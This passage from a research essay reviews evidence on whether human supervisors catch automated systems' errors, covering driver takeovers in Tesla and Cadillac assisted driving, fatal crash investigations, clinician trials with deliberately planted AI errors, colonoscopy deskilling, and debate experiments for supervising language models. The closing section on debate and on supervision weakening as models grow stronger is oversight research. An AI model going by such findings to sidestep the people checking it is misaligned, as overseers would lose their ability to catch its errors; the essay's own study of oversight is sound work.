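Drivers' own accounts help explain why so many of MIT's takeovers came early. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 people who used Autopilot or a test version of Full Self-Driving. Many switched the system off because they expected it to fail, such as in bad weather or on an unusual road. Others did so after harsh braking or jerky steering, because a passenger was uncomfortable, or because the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other drivers. Nordhoff and De Winter also recruited through online Tesla communities,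 and 91% of interviewees were men.

Their findings make disengagements a doubtful measure of the car's mistakes. A driver who takes over out of embarrassment may be overriding a safe decision, and Nordhoff and De Winter point out that drivers lose any safety benefit of automation if they switch it off when it would have driven better than they do. Such takeovers count towards *w*, the chance that a supervisor overrides a correct decision. Most do no harm, because an attentive person who takes over on a clear road usually drives well.

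### How quickly drivers take over

When a car signals the driver to take over, *c* depends on how long the driver needs to do so. Some of the best real-road evidence comes from 14 Boston-area drivers who each used a Cadillac CT6 for a month. Its Super Cruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks their attention. Over 5,514 miles of use, the system disengaged itself 265 times, or about once every 21 miles.

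Before these requests, the drivers had no hands on the wheel 78% of the time. They took an average of 2.4 seconds to start steering if their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it. At 70 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. Few of the requests seem to have been urgent. Three quarters came in daylight and 91% on dry roads, and the car kept itself in the lane until the driver steered. People might respond faster in an obvious emergency, or more slowly without the hour of on-road training that these drivers received.

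The requests also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. The share of glances at the road fell from 80% in the ten seconds before a request to 69% in the ten seconds after it, while the share at the instrument panel rose from 6% to 24%. It took about six seconds for drivers' attention to start returning to the road. The alert came with no explanation, so they were probably trying to find out what they needed to do.

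A disagreement alarm could easily have the same effect, since Fridman's prototype showed its warning on a screen and did not name the hazard. The prototype could also take about a second to raise the alarm. If a driver then took 2.4 seconds to respond, a car at 70 mph would travel roughly 100 metres before they corrected it.

The form of a warning affects how quickly drivers respond. In a driving study where a virtual meeting distracted people, an emergency-style warning made them take over significantly faster. But the effect would probably fade with an alarm like Fridman's if about four in five of its warnings were false.

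### What attention reminders teach

Carmakers can also try to keep drivers attentive all the time, so that less depends on a last-second warning. Autopilot gives inattentive drivers escalating alerts. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows down and then locks the driver out of Autopilot.

Researchers found that drivers using these reminders learned to respond faster. Alerts escalated less often in the second half of the study, and lockouts (16 in all) became less frequent over time. But the drivers also spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more, so they triggered more first alerts as the study went on.

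The reminders changed drivers' behaviour, but partly by making them better at answering the alert rather than at watching for the car's errors. The San Antonio driver's Ford had a similar weakness, since a 0.2-second glance was enough to pass its camera check. A stricter system could require longer looks at the road before resetting its timer, but it would still have trouble with people like the test-track drivers, who were looking straight at the object they hit.

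Carmakers in the United States have a lot of freedom in designing these safeguards. Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chair, said in Fortune (2026) that there were no clear federal safety standards for such systems and that they could therefore vary greatly between companies. Evidence about Cadillac's monitoring may be of little use in judging a Ford or a Tesla.

None of these road studies tested a disagreement alarm. Fridman and colleagues evaluated theirs on recorded disengagements, so they could determine when the alarm would have sounded but not whether drivers would have responded. Displays of a single system's uncertainty have had some testing with people. In a 2013 driving-simulator experiment, drivers who could see how confident the car was took over faster when needed, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. The faster takeovers are encouraging for *c*, provided the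 display is accurate. If the car is confident and wrong, the display gives drivers another reason to look away from the road.

### What can be learned from crashes

Investigators usually reconstruct a fatal crash in far more detail than researchers can record ordinary driving. However, crash files contain only the errors that nobody corrected, so they can show how supervision fails but not how often it fails.

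The best-known case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car hit her. The NTSB found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the collision. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

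The operator failed at *d*, and by the time of the alert *c* was practically zero. But the software's changing classifications were a sign of trouble, and even a crude alarm based on them could have sounded several seconds earlier, which might have given the operator time to brake. A camera inside the car was also filming the operator, so filming people does not guarantee that they will pay attention.

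The NTSB blamed the operator's distraction, and also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency. Visual Expert, a website on human perception in accidents, argues that watching a highly reliable machine is a different task from driving, so the operator should not be judged by what an attentive driver would have seen. This argument is persuasive for lapses of attention in general, but less so for distraction by a phone, which the operator could have put away.

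Some drivers catch the car's errors in time. David Aylor managed active safety testing at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* reports that when he tested Autopilot in a Model S, it sometimes lost track of the lane markings and began to drift, or even steer off the road, before he intervened. It crossed lane lines without warning him. The article also mentions a Chicago-area driver who filmed himself dropping his phone just as his Tesla was about to hit a barrier where the road split. His near miss produced no crash report, and most near misses are not filmed either.

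The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in 2024 after crashes in which Tesla's self-driving software failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the agency upgraded the investigation in spring 2026 to an "engineering analysis", a stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation covers 3.2 million cars, and as of July the agency had not announced its findings.

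Fog makes a missing alert especially dangerous because the driver can't see far either. A driver who waits for the obstacle to appear may have only a second or two left. But the driver can see the fog and could take over before anything goes wrong, as most of MIT's drivers did in tricky situations. Whether drivers do this in fog depends on whether they know the car may not alert them.

NHTSA has also been examining 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the software. The incidents include more than a dozen crashes and fires, and nearly two dozen injuries. An attentive driver could presumably have prevented some of these, but the totals don't show how many similar violations other drivers stopped.

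### When the driver causes the harm

The driver, rather than the car, may have made the error in the June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas. He or she overrode Full Self-Driving by flooring the accelerator and hit a house. The victim was a 76-year-old woman standing in her front room. The Associated Press wrote that the NTSB's findings suggested the software was not to blame, but the report is preliminary and NHTSA is investigating the crash separately. The victim's family is suing both Tesla and the driver, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026).

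If the car would otherwise have continued safely, this is a worst-case example of *w*, though an odd one, because investigators have not said that the driver was trying to correct anything. He may have pressed the wrong pedal, as people also do in cars without automation. The crash shows that a person with full power to intervene can do terrible harm, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

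It also shows how hard it is to design an override. If a car obeys every press of the accelerator, it will carry out a driver's mistakes, but if it ignores some, it might trap a driver who is trying to escape a collision. Braking is usually the safer intervention, so designers could have the car always obey the brake but check whether a full press of the accelerator on a residential street is a mistake.

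### Records that begin with the car's errors

Each kind of evidence on drivers selects its cases in a way that hides part of the answer:

| Evidence | How a case enters the records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement studies | The driver or the car ends the automation | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Glance studies | Researchers film ordinary driving | Whether there was an error to see |
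| Takeover studies | The car asks the driver to act | Errors that the car does not detect |
| Crash investigations | Someone crashes | Errors that the driver corrected |

To estimate *d* and *c*, researchers would have to start from the car's errors, whether or not anyone reacted. They could review randomly chosen hours of driving, or run better software over the recordings afterwards to find moments when the car misjudged the road. For each error, they would need four times:

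1. when the error or the hazard first became visible
2. when the driver's eyes reached it
3. when the driver braked or steered
4. the last moment at which braking or steering would have prevented harm

*d* is the share of errors that the driver recognised, and *c* is the share of those that the driver corrected before the last moment. The second time shows whether a driver who failed did not look or looked but did not react, which call for different remedies. Researchers could also work out *w* from the same recordings by checking what the car would probably have done each time a driver overrode it.

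As in the proposed test of the alarm on accidents, about 100 serious errors would give a useful estimate. If such errors occurred once in 10,000 miles (an invented rate), recording 100 would take a million miles of driving, about nine times what MIT recorded under Autopilot. The drivers should include people who have used the system for years and people who don't use Tesla forums.

A carmaker could easily collect this data. In 2019 Musk told Fridman that about 400,000 Teslas already had the cameras and sensors to send back detailed data, and that the company tried to distinguish drivers who took over for convenience from those who did so because Autopilot was not working properly. Outsiders get much less information, even about deadly crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more in the US in which federal filings listed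 one of the systems as engaged, but redactions limit what the public can learn from those records. Regulators could require companies to give independent researchers the four times for every serious error, with the drivers' identities removed.

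## Do clinicians notice and correct a wrong AI?

Researchers can safely give doctors wrong advice about past or invented patients and count how many follow it. Making a moving car misjudge the road to test its driver would be dangerous. The medical trials show the doctor every error, and the doctor only has to change an answer to correct it, so *r* and *c* are close to one. The results therefore mostly measure *d*, the chance that the doctor recognises the error.

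### A program that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 German-speaking physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Neely cited this trial against judging first. The researchers told the physicians that an AI system with 96% accuracy in validation would advise them, but had set its recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten recommendations were right, then six of the next ten, then five of the next ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

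The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Each question had only two possible answers, so 58% is also the share of wrong recommendations they rejected in the last block, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

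In the first block, the recommendations were right 90% of the time and the physicians only 81%, so the physicians must have overridden some correct advice. The share of correct recommendations they overrode, *w*, was at least 9.5%, which is high for a supervisor who reviews every case, and it was as high as 21% if they also corrected every wrong recommendation.

Physicians' trust in the system fell, but their confidence in their own answers fell faster. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made physicians doubt themselves instead of the system.

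### Judging before seeing the answer

Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound first, and could then revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing. It is meant to make people treat the machine's answer as a second opinion, because they have already committed to their own.

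The two groups did about equally well overall, but in the last block the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for the others. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published spread, runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore decent evidence that judging first didn't protect these physicians, but weak evidence that it harmed them.

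The physicians' first answers were no less accurate at the end than at the beginning. But once the system became unreliable, their answers after seeing its advice were less accurate than their first answers. Some physicians evidently abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong recommendation.

Switching was not foolish if they believed what they had been told. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone (an invented figure) and believes that the system is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds that the system is the one that's right are

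$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.25}{0.04 \times 0.75} = 8$$

or eight to one. Judging first makes the disagreement visible, but it doesn't tell the physician who is wrong.

How often the physician and the system disagree is the better clue. If the system were as good as advertised, this physician should disagree with it in about 27% of cases, but in the last block the figure would be 75%. Few people keep count while they work, but a computer that stores the physician's first answers could do so and alert the hospital when disagreements rise. The physician would then serve as the secondary system in something like Fridman's design. The count could reveal that a program is failing within a few dozen cases, though it wouldn't help catch an isolated error.

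Other research supports judging first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes work in which physicians used an AI's explanations to check their own thinking, but deferred to it noticeably more when they saw its suggestion before forming a judgement. The effect was particularly strong when the explanation came first. That may explain some of the difference between the results, since a written explanation can sway a reader much more than the single word "abnormal". It could also be that judging first works against persuasion but not against a machine with a stated accuracy of 96%.

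### Wrong advice on written cases

The heart-sound result fits a 2023 JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. That brought it down to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Adding image explanations to the predictions raised it to 63.9%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

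*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while some of the other group's suggestions contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. The trial's registration, listed by MedPath, describes the errors as subtle but meant to be recognisable to a trained doctor.

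Physicians offered error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 points. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the physicians who didn't consult it scored the same in both groups, the gap among those who did was about 17 points.

Bad advice did harm in both trials, but the similar losses were measured against different baselines. Jabbour's clinicians did 11.3 points worse than they had without AI. Qazi's did 11.6 points worse than colleagues who had good AI advice, so part of that gap comes from the help those colleagues received. It's unclear how much worse the planted errors made Qazi's clinicians do than they would have done without AI.

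Similar results exist for other kinds of image. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being warned that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved performance overall but misled readers on hard cases.

### Learning from what happens to patients

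A doctor who can't see an error in a single case might still learn from how patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), using two online experiments with 223 physicians in all. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

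The labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, as 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
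| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the labels look true. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. Someone would have had to compare only the treated patients in each group to see that their recovery rates were the same.

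The physicians' mistake was harder to excuse in the second experiment, because they could make a reasonable comparison. They treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left about 19 untreated. About eight of the 11 and 13 of the 19 would have recovered, yet the physicians still rated the useless drug at 47.

Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians through an online survey platform and took their word that they were doctors. They also concede that deferring to a classification may be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar and nothing suggests that the system is experimental. That is a fair defence of the treatment decisions but a weaker one of the ratings, in which the physicians judged what the drug had done for patients they had just seen. Outcomes in real practice usually arrive later and have many possible causes, so they are harder to learn from than those in the study.

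### When clinicians overruled the machine

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, recounts a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists were rating how suspicious each mammogram looked:

| Radiologists | Correct before the wrong suggestions' effect | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
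|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted more than twice as often as the novices but still got most of these mammograms wrong.

Clinicians did better in a 2026 study of ear images, where the errors were the AI's own. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 assessments in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, of which 379 were right and 16 were wrong. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final answer was right in 33 of those.

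These counts put limits on how well the clinicians told good advice from bad. The AI must have been wrong in the 16 accepted cases and in the 33 where a clinician correctly overruled it. So when wrong advice contradicted their first diagnosis, they accepted it at most 33% of the time (16 of 49). By the same reasoning, they accepted at least 84% of the correct advice that contradicted them. This is much better than the heart-sound result, although clinicians judged first in both studies.

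Of the 104 times clinicians rejected the AI's advice, 71 ended in a wrong diagnosis. Professors of ear medicine accepted conflicting advice less often than senior residents did (66% against 84%), but when they rejected it, they were right only 42% of the time, slightly less often than the senior residents. These figures don't cover cases in which the clinician and the AI began with the same wrong answer.

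Evidence from real care is also encouraging. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in only a quarter of cases, but the harm was still serious, as 10% of all cases led to unnecessary drugs, including blood thinners.

In both the ear and heart-rhythm cases, the clinician could look at the evidence and reach a diagnosis without the machine. An electrocardiogram shows the trace beside the software's reading, and doctors learn to read traces themselves. They probably also know from practice that this software makes this kind of mistake, and often have time to repeat the test. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could replay each sound, but nearly half had no professional experience, and they had no reason to expect any particular error. Vinas's physicians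 knew nothing about the disease except what they learned from the labels and outcomes.

Expertise alone does not reliably predict what clinicians do with AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found ten studies of the question, with mixed results. Experts can also be too quick to dismiss AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached wrong diagnoses in 16% of cases. The published percentages imply that the AI and the examiner were both wrong in only about 10% of cases, so ignoring correct advice was a bigger problem for these examiners than following wrong advice.

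### A traffic light for the machine's answer

If clinicians can't tell which advice to doubt, a second system might flag it for them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI use. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating, which was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

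The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so physicians made some use of being shown where to look. This is about the closest medicine has come to testing arguing machines with people.

The result probably overstates how well the traffic light works, though. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Language models often share the errors ChatGPT makes naturally, and the light would stay green when they do. Qazi and colleagues also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the 7.6 points can't be credited to either alone. The heart-sound trial gives some reason to be wary of the benchmark figure, because a high one may persuade physicians to give up correct answers.

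### Do clinicians lose the skill?

Judging a machine's answer usually takes the same skill as doing the work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of that skill among 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off according to the date.

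The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the AI software was introduced. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

If the software caused this, it did so within about three months, in doctors with an average of 27 years' experience. But Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the different patients may have had fewer adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding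 that AI alone was responsible.

A secondary result in the paper adds to the doubt. During the same months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. A loss of skill might explain this if the software only partly made up for it, but so might a heavier workload or a change in patients. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

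A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
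|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the software was statistically significant. They didn't clearly keep it afterwards, but neither group got significantly worse.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted work was measured. Having the software on some days may weaken attention on the days without it. This would be more a loss of habit than of skill, and it may fade once the software is removed for good. The Norwegian study also left out growths under 5 mm, which the Polish study counted. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small growths, which would fit the steady number of advanced adenomas, the Norwegian study could have missed a similar decline.

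Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline in the three years after the software arrived. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal, but doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. The evidence so far makes a short-term decline plausible and a permanent one doubtful, at least for this task. No colonoscopy study here tested whether doctors who had used AI for months became worse at spotting its mistakes, the skill a supervisor needs.

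### How far the trials carry over to a ward

Planted errors were far more common than a hospital would tolerate. In the heart-sound trial half of all recommendations were wrong, in the traffic-light trial half of the cases contained errors, and in the mammography experiment 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Song and Wolfe's work on rare hazards suggests that clinicians would catch a smaller share if errors were rare. Fatigue and time pressure would probably make clinicians miss more, and in an editorial on Jabbour's study, Rohan Khera and colleagues expected the usual time pressures to compound errors from automation bias.

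The heart-sound program also failed much faster than most real programs would, going from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slow decline over months would be harder to notice. The participants were unusually junior (18 of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students), but experience made no difference to the results.

Other features of the trials may make clinicians look worse than they are. Written cases and recordings leave out the patient who looks far too well for the diagnosis, the nurse who questions a prescription and the test result that arrives the next morning. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis at noon may correct it by evening, but this would still be scored as a failure. That scoring is about right for a clot-dissolving drug, which works or causes bleeding within hours, but too strict for a slow-growing tumour.

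### What a decisive ward trial would measure

A better trial would use a working program, the errors it makes in normal use, and real patients. Researchers could randomly assign days or wards to different arrangements, as the Polish centres did with their software. One group of clinicians would see the AI's advice in the usual way, another would make their own judgement before seeing it, a third would get a warning when a second system disagreed, and a fourth would work without AI. Independent specialists who had not seen the AI's answer would check a random sample of all cases, because checking only the disputed ones would miss every error that the clinician and the AI shared.

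The researchers would record:

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| *d*, errors recognised | Share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the clinician questioned or rejected |
| *c*, errors corrected in time | Share of recognised errors that the clinician put right before the patient came to harm |
| *w*, correct advice overturned | Share of the AI's correct recommendations that the clinician replaced with a wrong decision |
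| Harm | Deaths, injuries and needless treatment in each group |
| Skill | Accuracy on cases without AI, before the trial and every few months during it |

They should separate obvious errors from subtle ones, and record how long each case took and how experienced the clinician was. The specialists would have to report dangerous errors immediately, so an error would count as missed if a specialist found it before the clinician did.

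By the usual statistical standards, such a trial would need about 170 errors per group to distinguish clinicians who catch 50% of errors from those who catch 65%. If the program erred in 2% of cases, specialists would have to check about 8,500 patients per group, and more if some clinicians were much better than others. The trial should also run for at least a year, because trust in a program that is nearly always right may take months to build.

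## Do arguments help people judge better, or only persuade them?

Argument-based interfaces are supposed to help a supervisor recognise a larger share of the machine's errors (*d*) without overturning a larger share of its correct decisions (*w*). For advice, this means people should reject wrong advice more often and accept right advice at least as often as before.

Mere persuasion moves both rates together, because more trusting people accept more advice of either kind and warier people reject more of both. A rise in accuracy doesn't rule this out. If the machine errs at rate *e* and a person reviews every decision, then

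$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - e)(1 - w) + e\,d$$

Suppose a program is right 87% of the time, and explanations make people 10 percentage points (an invented figure) more likely to accept any recommendation it makes. Their accuracy rises by 7.4 points, though they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting *d* and *w* separately, or by using advice that is right half the time, so that accepting more of it indiscriminately doesn't raise accuracy. Most experiments on debate take the second approach.

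### Debates before human judges

The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories, and to pick supporting excerpts. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer each question, with the whole story available. The workers did better with the excerpts than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not help.

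A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), tested whether arguments help when each side can reply with counter-arguments. It allowed up to five minutes per judgement and used the 16 best judges from a pilot. They were right 74.8% of the time with excerpts only and 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

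In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges. Their 19 participants, mostly student debaters from New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software verified. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, against 74% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the right answer in half of the sessions. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 argued instead of people (78% with debate, 80% with one adviser).

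Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by generating 16 drafts of each argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. Their 21 judges, who couldn't see the story either, reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with no help.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a topic most people had opinions about, rather than on science-fiction stories the judges hadn't read. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

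Although overall accuracy barely changed with the single adviser, the judges became much more likely to agree with the adviser and hardly any better at telling when they should. Based on the published counts, the share of correct judgements rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser was wrong.

The newest experiment, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again made no real difference.

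Each question had two answers, so judges who started at 41.3% accuracy would have gained nearly nine of the 16 points by guessing at random. The percentages imply that this condition had about 92 judges, too few to show that their final accuracy was better than chance. The experiment is good evidence that debate can make people doubt a false belief, but weak evidence that it leads them to the truth.

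| Experiment | People | With one adviser | With both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 | Not tested | 74.8% → 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | About 50% → 74% | About 50% → 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | 507 in five conditions | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

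The first figure in each pair is accuracy without the arguments. For Michael's group, that figure is an estimate, because most judges started by giving each answer close to a 50% chance.

### Why the results differ

Hidden information explains most of the pattern. Parrish's judges could read the story themselves, so they learned little from the arguments that they couldn't find out on their own. Khan's judges could learn about the story only from the debaters. Debate added 28 points there, but a single adviser who was wrong half the time added 18, presumably because even a dishonest adviser has to quote something. The other ten points better measure what an opponent adds. The 2026 paper also cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly when the debaters had no hidden text.

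A clinician is between these cases. She can open the patient's record but may not have time to read all of it, so a system that finds the relevant line would give her new information. Parrish's first experiment suggests that the line might help her more than the argument around it.

The length of the exchange seems to matter less. Adding counter-arguments did not make debate helpful in Parrish's second experiment, and Khan's judges did no better when they could question the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where the judges were language models, one-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates. Reading a separate case for each answer worked almost as well as a debate on easy questions (82.2% against 82.5%) and somewhat less well on hard ones (62.0% against 65.7%), so most of the benefit came from hearing both sides, with or without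 replies. Stopping too soon can still lead to mistakes, though. Michael's group found that in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had decided after one round, before either side could answer the other.

The debaters' skill matters more. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and gave Michael's judges less than half as much evidence per round as the human debaters did. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side had overlooked important evidence. In Khan's tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive single advisers, who had no opponent to challenge them, led to less accurate ones.

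The effect of debate is less clear when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four methods succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### When the machine is usually right

In these experiments, either side was equally likely to be right, which would not be the case in a hospital. A judge who picks the right side 88% of the time rejects 88% of wrong recommendations but also 12% of right ones. If a program erred in 2% of cases, a supervisor who held a debate on every case and followed the verdict would raise the error rate to 12%.

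A better supervisor would remember that the program is usually right. Before the debate, the odds that it is right are 49 to 1. If the debate goes against it, they fall to

$$49 \times \frac{0.12}{0.88} \approx 6.7$$

or about seven to one, so the program is still right in 87% of such cases. Even a confident verdict would not be enough to overturn it. Khan's judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and right on 94% of those, which would leave the odds at about three to one in the program's favour.

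Debate is far more useful once an alarm has flagged the doubtful cases. If the program were wrong in 40% of disputed cases (an invented figure) and the judge were as accurate on those as on other cases, a verdict against the program would be right 83% of the time. Disputed cases are probably harder to judge, so the real figure would be lower, but combining an alarm with arguments should both improve accuracy and reduce the workload.

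### Explanations for a single recommendation

Most software that explains its answers gives only reasons that support them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested such explanations with 1,626 people. Participants either classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw reasons, either highlighted words or short written justifications.

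The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy did not significantly improve, even when a person wrote the explanations. Bansal's group point out that earlier studies with better results used an AI far more accurate than its users. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. When the gap is that large, almost anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their accuracy.

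On the book reviews that the AI got wrong, explanations raised participants' accuracy by about 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most of those errors were easy for people to spot, so participants may have learned to trust the AI less.

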